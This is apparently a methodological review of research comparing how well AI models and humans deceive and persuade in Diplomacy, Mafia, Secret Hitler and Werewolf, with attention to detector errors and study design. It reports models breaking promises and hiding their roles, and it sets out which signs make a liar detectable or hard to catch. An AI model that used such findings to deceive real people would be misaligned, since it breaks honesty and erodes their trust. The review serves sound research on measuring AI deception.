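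People broke promises to other people about twice as often as Cicero did, and their attempts to persuade other people succeeded about twice as often. Wongkamjan and colleagues base their overall verdict in favour of people on these two differences.

Cicero's attempts to persuade succeeded much less often than people's, but it made up for much of the difference by sending more messages. Both sides tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but each copy of Cicero sent each human opponent about 26 messages per game, while one person sent another about 16. At their respective success rates, this works out to about 27 successes per game for every 100 pairs of human sender and human recipient, and about 22 for every 100 pairs of Cicero and a human recipient.

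The broken-commitment percentages are low partly because they are shares of all messages, including greetings and remarks about past turns. If only 6.7% of messages contain a fully specified move, as in the annotated chat, then very roughly, people broke 23% of their specific promises to other people and Cicero broke 11% of its own. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which had general-purpose language models play the game, reports its rates per promise. Its models broke 60–78% of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but kept more of their promises to defend or stay neutral. They also seemed to favour promises that were easy to keep. A model can lower its rate by promising only what it would do anyway, so a fair comparison has to count those promises separately from ones that require a sacrifice.

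People labelled each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie. They marked 273 messages to Cicero and 45 messages to other people as lies. The paper gives these as 3.7% and 0.6%, but both are percentages of all the messages people sent. Counted separately, people marked 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to other people as lies. The rate for Cicero was therefore less than three times as high, rather than six times as the paper's percentages suggest.

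Marked lies and broken commitments are quite different. In a check of 1,611 messages, players had marked 75 as lies and experts identified 16, but only three messages were on both lists. Players often lied about friendships and alliances, which the experts' labels and the detector mostly missed. They also broke promises they had marked as true. In one case, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, labelled the message true, and then moved into Burgundy.

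**Lies that recipients suspected.** People thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, but only 7.1% of the messages from other people, even though people broke more promises. These figures reflect suspicion more than deceit. People flagged 162 messages from one another, but only five of these were among the 45 that their senders had marked as lies. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about three. Such ratings cannot replace a record of who lied, but they are still useful because a liar whom nobody suspects has an advantage.

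### What errors in the detectors do to the rates

The broken-commitment detector's mistakes matter because broken commitments are so rare. In a sample of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39, and experts agreed with 20 of those. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.51. It missed eight that the experts had found, so its recall, the share of real cases it caught, was 20 out of 28, or 0.71. The persuasion detector did better, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

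The 19 false alarms amount to only 0.4% of the messages in which experts saw nothing wrong. But the detector flagged just 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, so false alarms could account for about half of them. If the detector makes the same errors on everyone's messages, then

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

This gives a true rate of about 1.6% for people writing to people and 0.5% for Cicero writing to people, so the human rate is about three times Cicero's, up from twice.

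However, the errors are probably not the same for both. The parser handles complicated sentences poorly and sometimes outputs a made-up move when the reply is just "Sure", and people may write such messages more often than Cicero does. If the false-alarm rate were 1% on human messages and 0.2% on Cicero's, the true rates would be about 0.8% for both. Those false-alarm rates average about 0.4% across all messages, which matches the expert check. The published figures are therefore compatible with no difference between humans and Cicero. Researchers need to measure precision and recall separately for each kind of sender, and should oversample flagged messages to get more than a few dozen cases.

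The persuasion result is harder to attribute to detector errors. If the detector's error rates are the same for humans and Cicero, correcting for them raises the human rate from 21.1% to about 24% and Cicero's from 10.9% to about 12%. For both rates to be about 16%, the detector would need something like 0.6 precision and 0.8 recall for human senders, and 0.9 precision and 0.6 recall for Cicero.

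### Were people really more persuasive?

Even if the detector is right, people may have rejected Cicero's suggestions because they came from a machine. The players knew that some opponents were bots and guessed which ones. By the end of the game, their guesses had an average F-score of 0.81 (a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect). Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded from this that people can reliably identify Cicero.

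The score is less impressive than it looks because about two thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero. If the F-score measures how well players picked out the bots, a player who called everyone a bot would have scored about 0.8. The rates at which players mistook people for bots and bots for people would be more informative.

Players lied to Cicero more than to humans, though, and were more suspicious of it, so they almost certainly had some idea of who was who. In 42 survey responses, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for other players. Distrust of machines could well explain part of the gap in persuasion. But players may also have distrusted Cicero because it made odd or unhelpful suggestions, in which case it really was less persuasive.

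The existing records could help separate these explanations. Players kept updating their guesses about who was human, so researchers could compare how often a player followed suggestions from a person and from Cicero when they believed both were human. If the gap disappears, distrust probably caused it. This comparison isn't perfect, because a persuasive bot may be more likely to pass as human. Randomly disclosing or hiding the machine's identity would be a better test.

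Cicero's position on the board may also have made other players less willing to follow its suggestions. Cicero was usually winning, and Diplomacy players usually try to stop whoever is winning. They may refuse to help a leader however well the leader argues. Researchers could control for this by comparing suggestions from players who held the same number of supply centres.

Another possible cause is how Cicero chooses its suggestions. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, it considered only moves that the other player was already fairly likely to make, and picked the one that was best for Cicero. Such suggestions will often match what the other player had planned, and the formula never counts matches as persuasion. If matches still count as attempts, Cicero's success rate is too low. For example, if half of Cicero's suggestions and a tenth of people's were already in the recipient's plan,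 removing them would raise Cicero's success rate to about 22% and people's to about 23%. These proportions are made up, but researchers could calculate the real ones from the recorded plans. They should count only suggestions that would change the recipient's plan.

So the study gives good evidence that players followed suggestions from humans more often than suggestions from Cicero, but much weaker evidence that the humans argued better for their suggestions.

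### Removing the talk

Researchers can also test how much talk contributes by removing it and seeing whether the player still wins. Wongkamjan and colleagues did this in 180 games in which copies of Cicero filled all seven seats. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four could not. In a third of the games, the three talkers wrote normally. In another third, they could send only messages about moves. In the rest, the software replaced their messages with random ones from earlier games, matched by year, sender and recipient.

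Talk made little difference. The best condition, messages about moves only, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). When a copy happened to draw France instead of Russia, a country of average strength, that added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6), about 14 times as much.

This supports the view that Cicero won through tactics, but it does not rule out that its messages helped. The average player ends up with about 4.9 supply centres, so a gain of 0.9, the top of the interval, would be almost a fifth more. The listeners were also all copies of Cicero, which rarely took up suggestions from any player. People are more responsive and hold grudges, so messages could help more against them. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten games in which Cicero would send people only messages about moves. That is too few, because even if the restriction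 cut Cicero's win rate from 83% to 60%, it would still have about a one in six chance of winning at least eight out of ten games.

Among human players, using negotiation tactics is associated with success. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from a large collection of human games for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. For each tactic, players who used it more often tended to gain more supply centres that year. The strongest correlation was for discussing moves (*r* = 0.24), which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in gains. Eventual winners also used the tactics more than losers with the same number of centres.

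Li and colleagues' data cannot show that talking caused the gains. A player with good prospects has more offers to discuss, and one who expects to lose may stop writing. Controlling for supply centres only partly corrects for this, because two players with five centres each can have very different prospects. An experiment that removes the talk avoids the problem because the researcher decides who may write.

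In any game with messages, researchers can run a set of games normally, repeat them from the same starting positions with one player's messages restricted, and compare the results. Different restrictions remove different parts of that player's communication.

| Restriction on one player | What the player loses |
|---|---|
| No messages | All influence through talk, and the ability to coordinate |
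| Scrambled messages | Any meaning, though the player still appears to take part |
| Messages about moves only | Rapport, arguments, excuses and flattery |
| Binding promises | The ability to promise one move and play another |

Silencing the agent is the easiest control to arrange, but it can show only that talk matters, not that manipulation does. The agent that O'Neill and colleagues silenced in their Risk-like game may have won less often largely because it could no longer make honest deals. A player whose messages are scrambled into nonsense may annoy potential allies and do worse than a silent one. It would be wise to run both controls.

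The binding condition, in which the software makes the player carry out every move it promises, comes closest to measuring the value of deceit. The player can still argue, flatter and make deals. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplomacy programs that negotiate joint plans as binding contracts, so binding promises are workable at least where they follow a fixed format. If a model wins 40% of its games normally and 30% when its promises bind, the freedom to break them adds about 10 percentage points to its win rate. Part of that would come from honest changes of plan, which the rule also prevents. The other players should not know about the rule, or they would trust the model more than usual. Running the same conditions with a person in the model's place would show whether people or models gain more from breaking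 promises.

Cicero's separate strategic module could plan moves without any messages. But a general-purpose language model that both talks and plans may play differently when it cannot write to anyone, or when the prompt describes the restriction. It seems better to let the model write as usual and block or change its messages afterwards. Its opponents' replies may still not fit what it wrote, but its instructions stay the same.

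### Spotting offers that are too good to be true

Recorded plans and final orders show what players did, but not how much a deception was worth. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates this by calculating what each side would gain or lose if the other followed a proposal or broke it. Its method, CTRL-D, uses the part of Cicero that predicts how well a player will do after a given set of moves.

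Suppose Germany asks England to send its fleet from Norway to St Petersburg, and promises to go to Sweden meanwhile. England can follow this proposal or stick to its own plan of staying in Norway. Germany can keep its promise or break it by attacking Norway. Write *u*(England's choice, Germany's choice) for the predicted value of the result to one of the players. CTRL-D then calculates three quantities:

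Bait = *u*(follow, keep) − *u*(own plan, keep), for England

Switch = *u*(follow, keep) − *u*(follow, break), for England

Edge = *u*(follow, break) − *u*(own plan, break), for Germany

Bait measures how much England gains by accepting the offer if Germany is honest, switch measures how much England loses if Germany is not, and edge measures how much Germany gains if England is deceived. In an invented example, the outcome is worth 26 to England if both countries follow the proposal, 20 if England stays in Norway and Germany goes to Sweden, and 12 if England leaves and Germany attacks. The bait is then 6 (26 − 20) and the switch is 14 (26 − 12). If attacking Norway is worth 28 to Germany when the fleet has left and 18 when it has stayed, the edge is 10 (28 − 18).

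An honest offer can have the same three values, since Germany may be tempted and still keep its word. CTRL-D therefore passes the values and the text of the message to a classifier trained on games in which people marked their own lies.

In a test on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of them marked as lies, CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, 19 of them correctly (precision 0.950), and missed 61 lies (recall 0.238). Its one false alarm was a promise that Germany kept but could have profited from breaking. A language model (Llama 3.1 8B) that judged the same messages directly caught 55% of the lies but flagged almost half of all messages. Only 9.5% of its flags were correct, barely better than the 8% expected from flagging everything. On Meta's much larger collection of games, where nobody had marked lies, people checked the messages CTRL-D flagged against the final orders and agreed with 72.7%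 of the flags.

Such high precision is useful for warning a player about a suspicious offer, but the low recall is a serious weakness when comparing people with models. Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal for it to evaluate. A player who lies by feigning loyalty or inventing excuses would therefore look honest. If models and people prefer different kinds of lie, the comparison would favour whichever side avoids concrete offers. Another problem is that the predicted values come from Cicero, which probably anticipates its own moves better than a person's. Researchers who want to compare Cicero with people should use a different program to calculate these values.

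The three quantities may be more useful for measuring damage than for detecting lies. A count of broken commitments gives a bluff over an empty sea the same weight as a trick that makes an ally lose two supply centres. Once researchers have identified the deceptions from plans and orders, they could use the switch value to estimate how much each victim lost by trusting the deceiver. They could then compare the average loss per game caused by people and by models in the same seat.

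## Judging deception from transcripts

In Diplomacy, researchers can compare what players said with the orders they wrote. Mafia has no orders, so a simpler method uses only the text. Researchers collect games played by people and games played by models, remove the roles, and give each transcript to a detector, which picks the players most likely to be deceivers. The group whose deceivers are correctly identified less often is counted as better at deceiving. Researchers can also run a new detector on old transcripts with little extra work.

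### How often the detector found the mafia

Kao and colleagues had copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play 35 games of Mafia against one another. Their human games came from *Putting the Con in Context* (Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero, 2022), for which 460 American crowd workers watched an instructional video and then played by text. Kao and colleagues used 28 of the 44 games, excluding those in which people had failed to vote or had technical trouble.

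The detector was GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. It read the public chat and votes up to a given day, but not the announcements of eliminated players' roles, and named two suspects. A three-day game therefore produced three transcripts, each containing the one before it. The table shows how often at least one of the two suspects was in the mafia (the counts are calculated from the published percentages).

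| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| All transcripts | 58 of 111 (52.3%) | 51 of 87 (58.6%) |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |

Kao and colleagues conclude from the totals that models deceive better than people. The gap is 6.4 percentage points. If all 198 transcripts were independent, its standard error would be about 7 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 8 points favouring people to 20 points favouring models.

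The transcripts are not independent, though. A detector that suspects the right player on day 2 will often still suspect them on day 3, and a four-day game counts four times in the total. Day 2 is the last day that every game reached, so taking only the day 2 transcripts gives one per game. The gap on that day is 5.7 points, with a standard error of 12.6. With so few games, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

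The detector named both mafia members in 8.1% of model transcripts and 12.6% of human ones. This gap is in the same direction, but it is also about the size of its standard error, even assuming the transcripts are independent. It adds little evidence because it comes from the same guesses.

Kao and colleagues call the result consistent regardless of the day, but on day 4 the detector did better on the model games by both measures. That reversal comes from only 9 and 8 games, too few to be evidence that people deceive better, but it means the result isn't consistent across days.

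The two groups also differ in how easy it is to guess right by luck. Two random names out of ten include at least one of the two mafia members 37.8% of the time (1 − 8/10 × 7/9). The human games had slightly fewer players on average, so luck helped a little more. A standard correction is

corrected score = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate),

where 0 means guessing and 1 means always being right. The corrected scores are 0.23 for the model games and 0.31 for the human games. The difference is 0.07 before rounding, and its standard error is about 0.12, again treating the transcripts as independent.

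Even these scores are probably too high. Kao and colleagues based the chance rate on random guessing among all the players, including those the mafia had killed at night. But the mafia kill only bystanders, so a detector can rule out every night victim. By day 3 of a ten-player game, that leaves eight suspects, and the chance rate rises to 46%. Averaged over all the transcripts, it is about 43% for the model games and 45% for the human ones, which lowers the corrected scores to roughly 0.17 and 0.24. The gap between them stays about the same, but the detector looks weaker on both kinds of game. On day 1 of the model games, it did slightly worse than random guessing, although Kao and colleagues write that accuracy was consistently above chance.

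### What else could have misled the detector

Even if a thousand more games confirmed the gap, it might not mean that models lie better, because the two sets of transcripts look very different.

The models' messages averaged 110 words, compared with 6 for people's. Models also sent more messages, so a model game came to about 30,000 words and a human game to about 430. The models produced around 9,000 words in a day of discussion, which lasted two and a half minutes. No human player could have read all of that in the time, so no one could have been deceived by all of it.

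Kao and colleagues consider whether such transcripts were too long for the detector to handle, but reject this because its accuracy rose as it read more days. However, each day also brings new votes and another night victim to rule out. In a ten-player game, the night victims alone raise the chance rate from 38% on day 1 to 52% on day 4. Players may also have mentioned an eliminated player's role the next day, which would have given the detector an answer unless the researchers removed those remarks too. The rise shows that a second day of evidence helps, but not that the detector reads 9,000 words of model chat as well as the 140 or so words in a day of human chat.

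The detector, GPT-4-Turbo, and the AI player, GPT-4o, come from the same company and probably learned from similar text. This could bias the result either way. The detector might classify GPT-4o's writing as honest because it resembles familiar text, or it might be unusually good at detecting changes in how GPT-4o writes. A test with one detector and one kind of player can't distinguish between these effects.

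A detector looks for players who stand out, so its accuracy depends on the honest players, the bystanders, as much as on the liars. If the bystanders also make wild accusations and defend themselves clumsily, the mafia will be hard to find even if they lie badly. In one example, the detector wrongly named a bystander called Ronny as mafia, partly because he had suggested that others were steering the conversation. Kao and colleagues present this mistake as evidence of the mafia's ability to deceive, but the detector's stated reasons were largely about what Ronny had said and how others had voted against him.

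Kao and colleagues count everything a mafia player says as a lie, because the role is deceptive. A mafia player who says very little, or only true things, can still escape the detector. Human players wrote about 45 words per game on average, so saying little was probably a common way to hide. The detector also used votes, so mafia players could reveal or hide their role without saying anything.

Most importantly, the models never had to fool a person, because no human played against them or tried to detect their deception. People might have found GPT-4o's mafia players stiff and suspicious, or trusted them more than they trusted any human player.

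### How to repair the design

To match message length, researchers should limit the agents to short messages while they play. Cutting long messages afterwards would be worse, because it could remove the part of an argument that gives a player away. Researchers could also look for human games with longer messages. *The Mafiascum Dataset* (de Ruiter and Kachergis, 2018) is another collection of human Mafia games, and it describes an earlier one by Zhou and Sung with 1,192 games from a Chinese website. Those games had six to eight players and a single deceiver, which would make scoring simpler because a detector would need to name only one player. Even after matching message length, researchers would still need to account for differences in language, rules and experience.

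Human detectors would show whether people can detect the lies when reading a transcript. Each reader should judge some human games and some model games in random order, without knowing which is which. It would be better for readers to rate how suspicious each player seems than to name two suspects. If a detector ranks a mafia member as the third most suspicious of ten players, it has nearly caught them, but under the two-name rule that member scores the same as one the detector doesn't suspect at all. Readers still differ from players, who have to answer accusations and may be voted out themselves.

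Researchers can use several model detectors at little extra cost. At least one should come from a different company than the players, and researchers should report whether all the detectors rank humans and models in the same order by how hard they are to catch. If only the detector from the players' own model family has more trouble catching models than humans, the result probably reflects that detector more than the models' skill at deceit.

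None of this controls for differences between human and model bystanders. Doing so requires putting a model into a human game, which loses most of the method's cost advantage. A cheaper check is to compare the detector's suspicion ratings for the bystanders in each set of games. If the ratings are much higher for model bystanders than for human ones, the model mafia could blend in more easily.

### Secret Hitler: can a detector say "unknown"?

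In Secret Hitler, the hidden fascists win by passing fascist policies or by getting the player with the Hitler card elected as chancellor. Bauer compared five open models with about 1,000 games by experienced players on secrethitler.io and concluded that humans are the more effective deceivers, contrary to Kao and colleagues.

Bauer also used Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, as a detector. After every round, it read what the fascist player had said and done and guessed that player's role. The score is the share of wrong guesses, with half credit if the detector confused an ordinary fascist with Hitler. An answer of "unknown" counted as a complete success for the deceiver, so a cautious detector raises everyone's score. Kao and colleagues avoided this by requiring two names, though a forced guess doesn't show how confident the detector was.

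On this score, models trained to reason at length did worse than the others, partly because a fault in how they were run occasionally put some of their private reasoning in the public chat. This exposed their plans, however good those plans were. Bauer plotted the score for the five models but not for people, so the results cannot show whether people or models deceive better.

The evidence on people is more indirect. Bauer points out that human players used much the same persuasion techniques in every role, which would help conceal their roles, while Llama's techniques varied with its role. The labels behind this claim are poor. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 32B, labeled the techniques with a precision of 0.076 against human annotators, so on average only about one label in 13 was right. Errors this frequent could easily hide real differences between human liberals and fascists. Bauer also used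 a more detailed list of techniques for Llama than for the comparison with people.

As ordinary fascists, the models won 24% to 59% of their games, compared with 58% for people. As Hitler, who also has to hide, they won 80% to 97%, compared with 55% for people. Bauer explains that Hitler does best by acting like an agreeable liberal, which language models do readily. However, the models played five-player games against four simple scripted agents, while the people played against other people, mostly in seven-player games. These differences affect both the win-rate comparison and the finding that model games were about 40% shorter.

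In the most quoted comparison, Bauer took the last round of human games, had an agent choose a chancellor and vote on the proposed government, and checked whether its vote matched the human expert's.

| Agent | Votes that matched the expert's |
|---|---|
| Rule-based agent | 86.7% |
| Llama 70B (3.3 in the results, 3.1 in the abstract) | 59.7% |
| Random agent | 53.8% |

These rates cover only the cases, about half of the total, in which the agent and the expert chose chancellors from the same party. The rule-based agent is also very simple. As a liberal it always votes yes, and as a fascist it votes yes only if the proposed government includes a fascist. Many games end because a government has just been elected, so the sample may contain unusually many yes votes, which would favor this agent.

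The vote test involves no deception, but a model that votes barely better than at random doesn't understand the position well. This is a reason for caution about the deception results, because a fascist who votes for the wrong government may lose or attract suspicion even if its lies are convincing.

### Labelling tactics in Diplomacy

A model can also label how players talk, without guessing who is lying. Li and colleagues used one to label the eight negotiation tactics mentioned earlier, and checked their judge more carefully than most. Three of the researchers labelled 128 messages by hand. Their agreement averaged 0.678 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On average, the judge agreed with them moderately, and more than crowd workers did. Apologies and compliments were easy to label, while personal thoughts were hard.

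AC1 can flatter a judge when a tactic is rare. Suppose that 4 messages in 100 contain an apology and a judge never finds any of them. The judge still agrees with the experts on the other 96 messages. The formula for a yes-or-no label is

AC1 = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), with *e* = 2*q*(1 − *q*),

where *a* is the share of messages on which the two agree and *q* is the average of their rates of saying yes. Here *a* is 0.96 and *q* is 0.02, so AC1 is 0.96. Cohen's kappa, a more common measure, would be 0. Li and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa has the opposite fault and can look very low when two good judges agree on almost everything. Neither number is enough for rare tactics, and it would help to report how many of the experts' apologies the judge actually found. The agreement may also be slightly too high because the researchers compared three models and four prompts on the same 128 messages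 and then used the best combination.

Li and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges from human games and had three small models each write the next reply. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, used the tactics in proportions closest to people's. A version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was the least similar. All three offered fewer personal thoughts and less reassurance than people, and they rarely joked, teased or admitted to being unsure. Further training on successful human messages made them somewhat more like people.

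Part of the difference may come from how the score handles message length. The judge marks each tactic as present (1) or absent (0), and the score is that mark divided by the number of sentences in the message. If a person reassures an ally in a one-sentence message and a model does so once in a four-sentence message, the person scores 1 and the model scores 0.25.

A message written in a human-like style can still make no sense. After the extra training, the Llama model promised in one reply to move an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St Petersburg, neither of which is possible in Diplomacy. A judge that looks for tactics would still mark this as a discussion of moves. The models also wrote only single replies and never submitted orders, so we can't tell whether they would have kept their promises. Li and colleagues' results show that people and these models negotiate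 differently, but they don't show which are better at misleading.

### Which verbal signs survive controls

Cui and colleagues tested whether liars use telltale words that a detector could count. They used 5,404 public speeches from their 150 games of Chinese Werewolf, in which 12 models took part. They first had to account for the special roles, because each has its own subjects to talk about. A seer, for example, reports whom they inspected during the night. A program that compares all the wolves with all the good players may therefore learn to recognise these subjects and only appear to recognise lies.

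The researchers demonstrated the problem with a simple text classifier, which told the wolves' side from the good side with 85.7% accuracy. But it did even better (89.8%) at telling the special good roles from ordinary villagers, even though both are on the same side. Any study that reports a high detection rate should include a check like this. This problem is less likely to affect the Mafia study, since its only roles were mafia and bystander.

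Cui and colleagues then compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, adjusting for speech length and for which model wrote the speech. Several differences remained, shown below in dictionary matches per 100 words.

| Type of language | Wolves compared with villagers |
|---|---|
| References to others | +0.147 |
| Emotional emphasis | +0.139 |
| Certainty | +0.074 |
| Uncertainty | +0.072 |
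| References to oneself | +0.036 |
| Aggression | −0.122 |
| Negation, defensiveness | No clear difference |

Wolves used more words of both certainty and uncertainty, so the counts don't support a simple claim that liars sound more confident or less confident. Both differences are tiny. For certainty, the gap is about one extra term per 1,350 words, far too little to identify a wolf from one speech.

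The result for emotional emphasis depends on one word, *tai* ("too"), which the dictionary counts as a sign of emotion. One wolf used it to argue that two matching inspection reports were "too much of a coincidence", which needn't express any feeling. When Cui and colleagues removed *tai* from the dictionary, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002. Removing any one of the other 12 words instead barely changed the difference.

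Human raters found clearer signs. Three Chinese speakers who knew the game, but not the players' roles, rated 392 speeches from 0 to 3. After the same adjustments, wolves scored 0.42 higher for over-explaining and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as reliable or fair. They also talked more about themselves and seemed more emotional to the raters. The raters saw no clear difference in unjustified confidence, even though wolves had used more words of certainty in the word count. Cui and colleagues chose most of these categories after looking at earlier results from the same project, so the ratings need repeating on new games.

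Five model judges also tried to tell wolves from villagers, using one speech at a time and two labelled examples of each role. On the same 480 speeches, where guessing would score 50%, their accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 70.2%. The choice of judge changed accuracy by 9.4 points, more than the 6.4-point gap between people and models in the Mafia study. Kao and colleagues used only one detector, so they could not check whether a better one would improve equally on human and model transcripts, which would leave the gap unchanged.

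One judge also tended to label players as good. In a wider comparison that included the special roles, it correctly identified 85% to 100% of the good players' speeches, depending on which model had written them, but only 35% to 70% of the wolves'. Counting only the wolves it missed would therefore overstate the wolves' skill at deception.

Signs of deception learned from one model may not help with another. In a separate test, classifiers trained on one model's speeches were right 95.9% of the time on those same speeches and 52.7% of the time on other models' speeches. The first figure is inflated because the classifiers had already seen the text, but the second is still low. Signs learned from people may also not help with models. GPT-4-Turbo described some behaviour in the Mafia games as "typical of mafia behavior", and it presumably learned what is typical largely from human players.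 If GPT-4o shows different signs, GPT-4-Turbo could miss deception that a human opponent would catch.

All these differences are between roles, and Cui and colleagues didn't check whether any statement was true. Wolves know who their teammates are and have a different goal, either of which could change how they talk even when they are honest. To test how much the assigned role matters, the researchers gave six models the same conversation and changed the instructions. When a model had to speak as a villager while secretly being a wolf, it used more words of certainty (+0.164) than when it really was a villager. This is better evidence that the assignment changes the language, though the identity and the speaking instructions changed together.

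The study had no human players, so it cannot show whether people who play wolves talk the same way. *Development of a Chinese werewolf deception database* describes a collection of human games that might help answer this. Each game also has 12 players, four of them werewolves. If human wolves over-explain as much as the models did, a detector could look for the same sign in both. If they don't, a detector that relies on over-explaining would catch more models than people, even if both were equally convincing to the other players.

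## Computing the result and its uncertainty

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model deceives people better than humans do. They choose a six-player game with one hidden deceiver, who is a person in half of the games and the model in the other half. The five targets are always people from the same pool. Based on earlier games, they expect human deceivers to win 40% of the time. The calculation for this example works for any substitution study that counts wins.

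### How many games to play

Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. They also aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. The number of games they need with each kind of deceiver is then roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ is the human win rate and *p*₂ the model's. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square brackets contain the variation due to luck in single games. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of games. If the model really wins 50%, *n* is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 384.

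Each pair of games, one of each kind, needs eleven people. If a game takes half an hour, including waiting time, and the researchers pay each person $15 an hour, the costs are as follows.

| Model's true win rate | Games with each kind of deceiver | Total player-hours | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1,529 | 8,400 | $126,000 |
| 50% | 384 | 2,100 | $32,000 |
| 60% | 94 | 520 | $7,800 |

Diplomacy would take far more player time. At three hours a game and seven seats, 384 games of each kind would need about 15,000 player-hours, which helps explain why the Cicero researchers analysed messages as well as wins.

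Published experiments are often much smaller. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), teams that included a person won 7 of 10 Werewolf games as the good team and 8 of 10 as the werewolves. The paper treats these games only as a consistency check, which is sensible because 8 wins out of 10 are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

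*CaM-Wolf* (2026) presents a Werewolf agent that watches the other players on video and speaks through an animated avatar. Sixteen volunteers each played five games with four agents. The volunteers won 45.2% of their games and the new agent won 46.8%, but the results table gives no margins of error. Detecting a true gap of 1.6 percentage points would take about 15,000 games with each kind of player, so the study is too small to show which of the two is better.

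### When players return

The formula assumes that every game is independent of the others. If the same person deceives in five games, though, the five results share that person's skill, so they are less informative than five games by different people. A standard correction multiplies the number of games by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of games per player and *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between players. With five games each and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. The tournament then needs 538 games of each kind instead of 384, which raises the pay to about $44,000.

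With an average win rate of 40%, even a *ρ* of 0.1 means that players' true win rates have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Many players would then win between 25% and 55% of their games in the long run. Recruiting more people for fewer games each reduces the total number of games needed. With two games per player, the design effect falls to 1.1 and 422 games are enough.

The correction matters most when a few people play many games. In *RuleSmith* (2026), a paper on balancing the rules of games automatically, three of the researchers played a strategy game against language-model agents. They won 55 of 60 games against a small model and 48 of 60 against a larger one. *RuleSmith* reports a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 96% for the first result, calculated under a "working independence assumption". With 20 games per person and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and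 the interval widens to about 72% to 98%. The wider interval accounts for differences in skill between the players, but not for their learning as they played or for the fact that people who designed the game are unusual players.

The simple formula doesn't cover the invented tournament, where targets also play more than one game and meet each other in different combinations. Researchers can check their plan by simulating a few thousand tournaments with a plausible spread of skill among deceivers and targets, analysing each one as they intend to analyse the real one, and counting how often they detect the difference.

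The model is a special case because the same player fills its seat in all 538 games. That is fine for a claim about this model with this prompt, but a claim about language models in general would need many models, just as a claim about people needs many people.

### Separating skill from position

Suppose that deceivers, whether human or AI, win 30% of their games when they speak early in the discussion and 50% when they speak late. People get early and late seats equally often, so they win 40%. The model was also supposed to get them equally often, but more of its early-seat games ended before completion, and three quarters of its completed games are from late seats. It wins 45% of those games (0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 50) and appears 5 points better than people, although it has the same skill.

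A regression can correct for this by comparing players in the same position. One suitable version is

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* × model + *c* × late seat + *u*,

where *p* is the chance that the deceiver wins. "Model" is 1 if the deceiver is the model and 0 if it is a person, and "late seat" is 1 or 0 in the same way. The term *u* is the skill of the individual person, and the regression estimates how widely it varies. In the example, *c* would absorb the advantage of speaking late and *b* would be zero. If the model really raised the win rate from 40% to 50% in a given seat, *b* would be about 0.41, the logarithm of 1.5, because the odds of winning would rise from 2 to 3 to even.

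The regression should treat the people as a sample from a larger group. If each person instead had a separate, unrestricted term, the model's term could be estimated only relative to one person chosen as the standard. Researchers can add similar terms for the targets and for the number of games a player has already played, so that they don't mistake learning for skill.

The analysis of a game with several roles also needs a term for role. Against another agent, the *CaM-Wolf* agent won 82% of its games as a werewolf and 38% as a villager. If it played werewolf instead of villager in one more game out of every ten, its overall win rate would rise by 4.4 points, nearly three times its lead over the volunteers.

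Suppose the tournament goes as planned, with balanced seats and 538 games of each kind. People win 215 (40%) and the model wins 280 (52%), a difference of 12 percentage points. If the games were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 6 to 18 points, but the design effect of 1.4 widens it to 5 to 19. The model is very probably the better deceiver in this game, but the researchers can't say whether its advantage is small or large.

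### Ratings and the Foaster leaderboard

When many players meet in different combinations, researchers often turn the results into a rating for each player. In the Elo system, familiar from chess, a player rated *R*₁ has an expected score against a player rated *R*₂ of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

In 2025 the French startup Foaster used Elo to rank seven models at Werewolf. In each game, one model played both werewolves and another played all four villagers. Every pair of models met ten times, five in each arrangement, for a total of 210 games. (The Decoder reported ten games per role, but that would make 420.) GPT-5 ranked first at 1,492, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second at 1,261. Under the Elo formula, this 231-point lead gives GPT-5 an expected score of 79% against Gemini.

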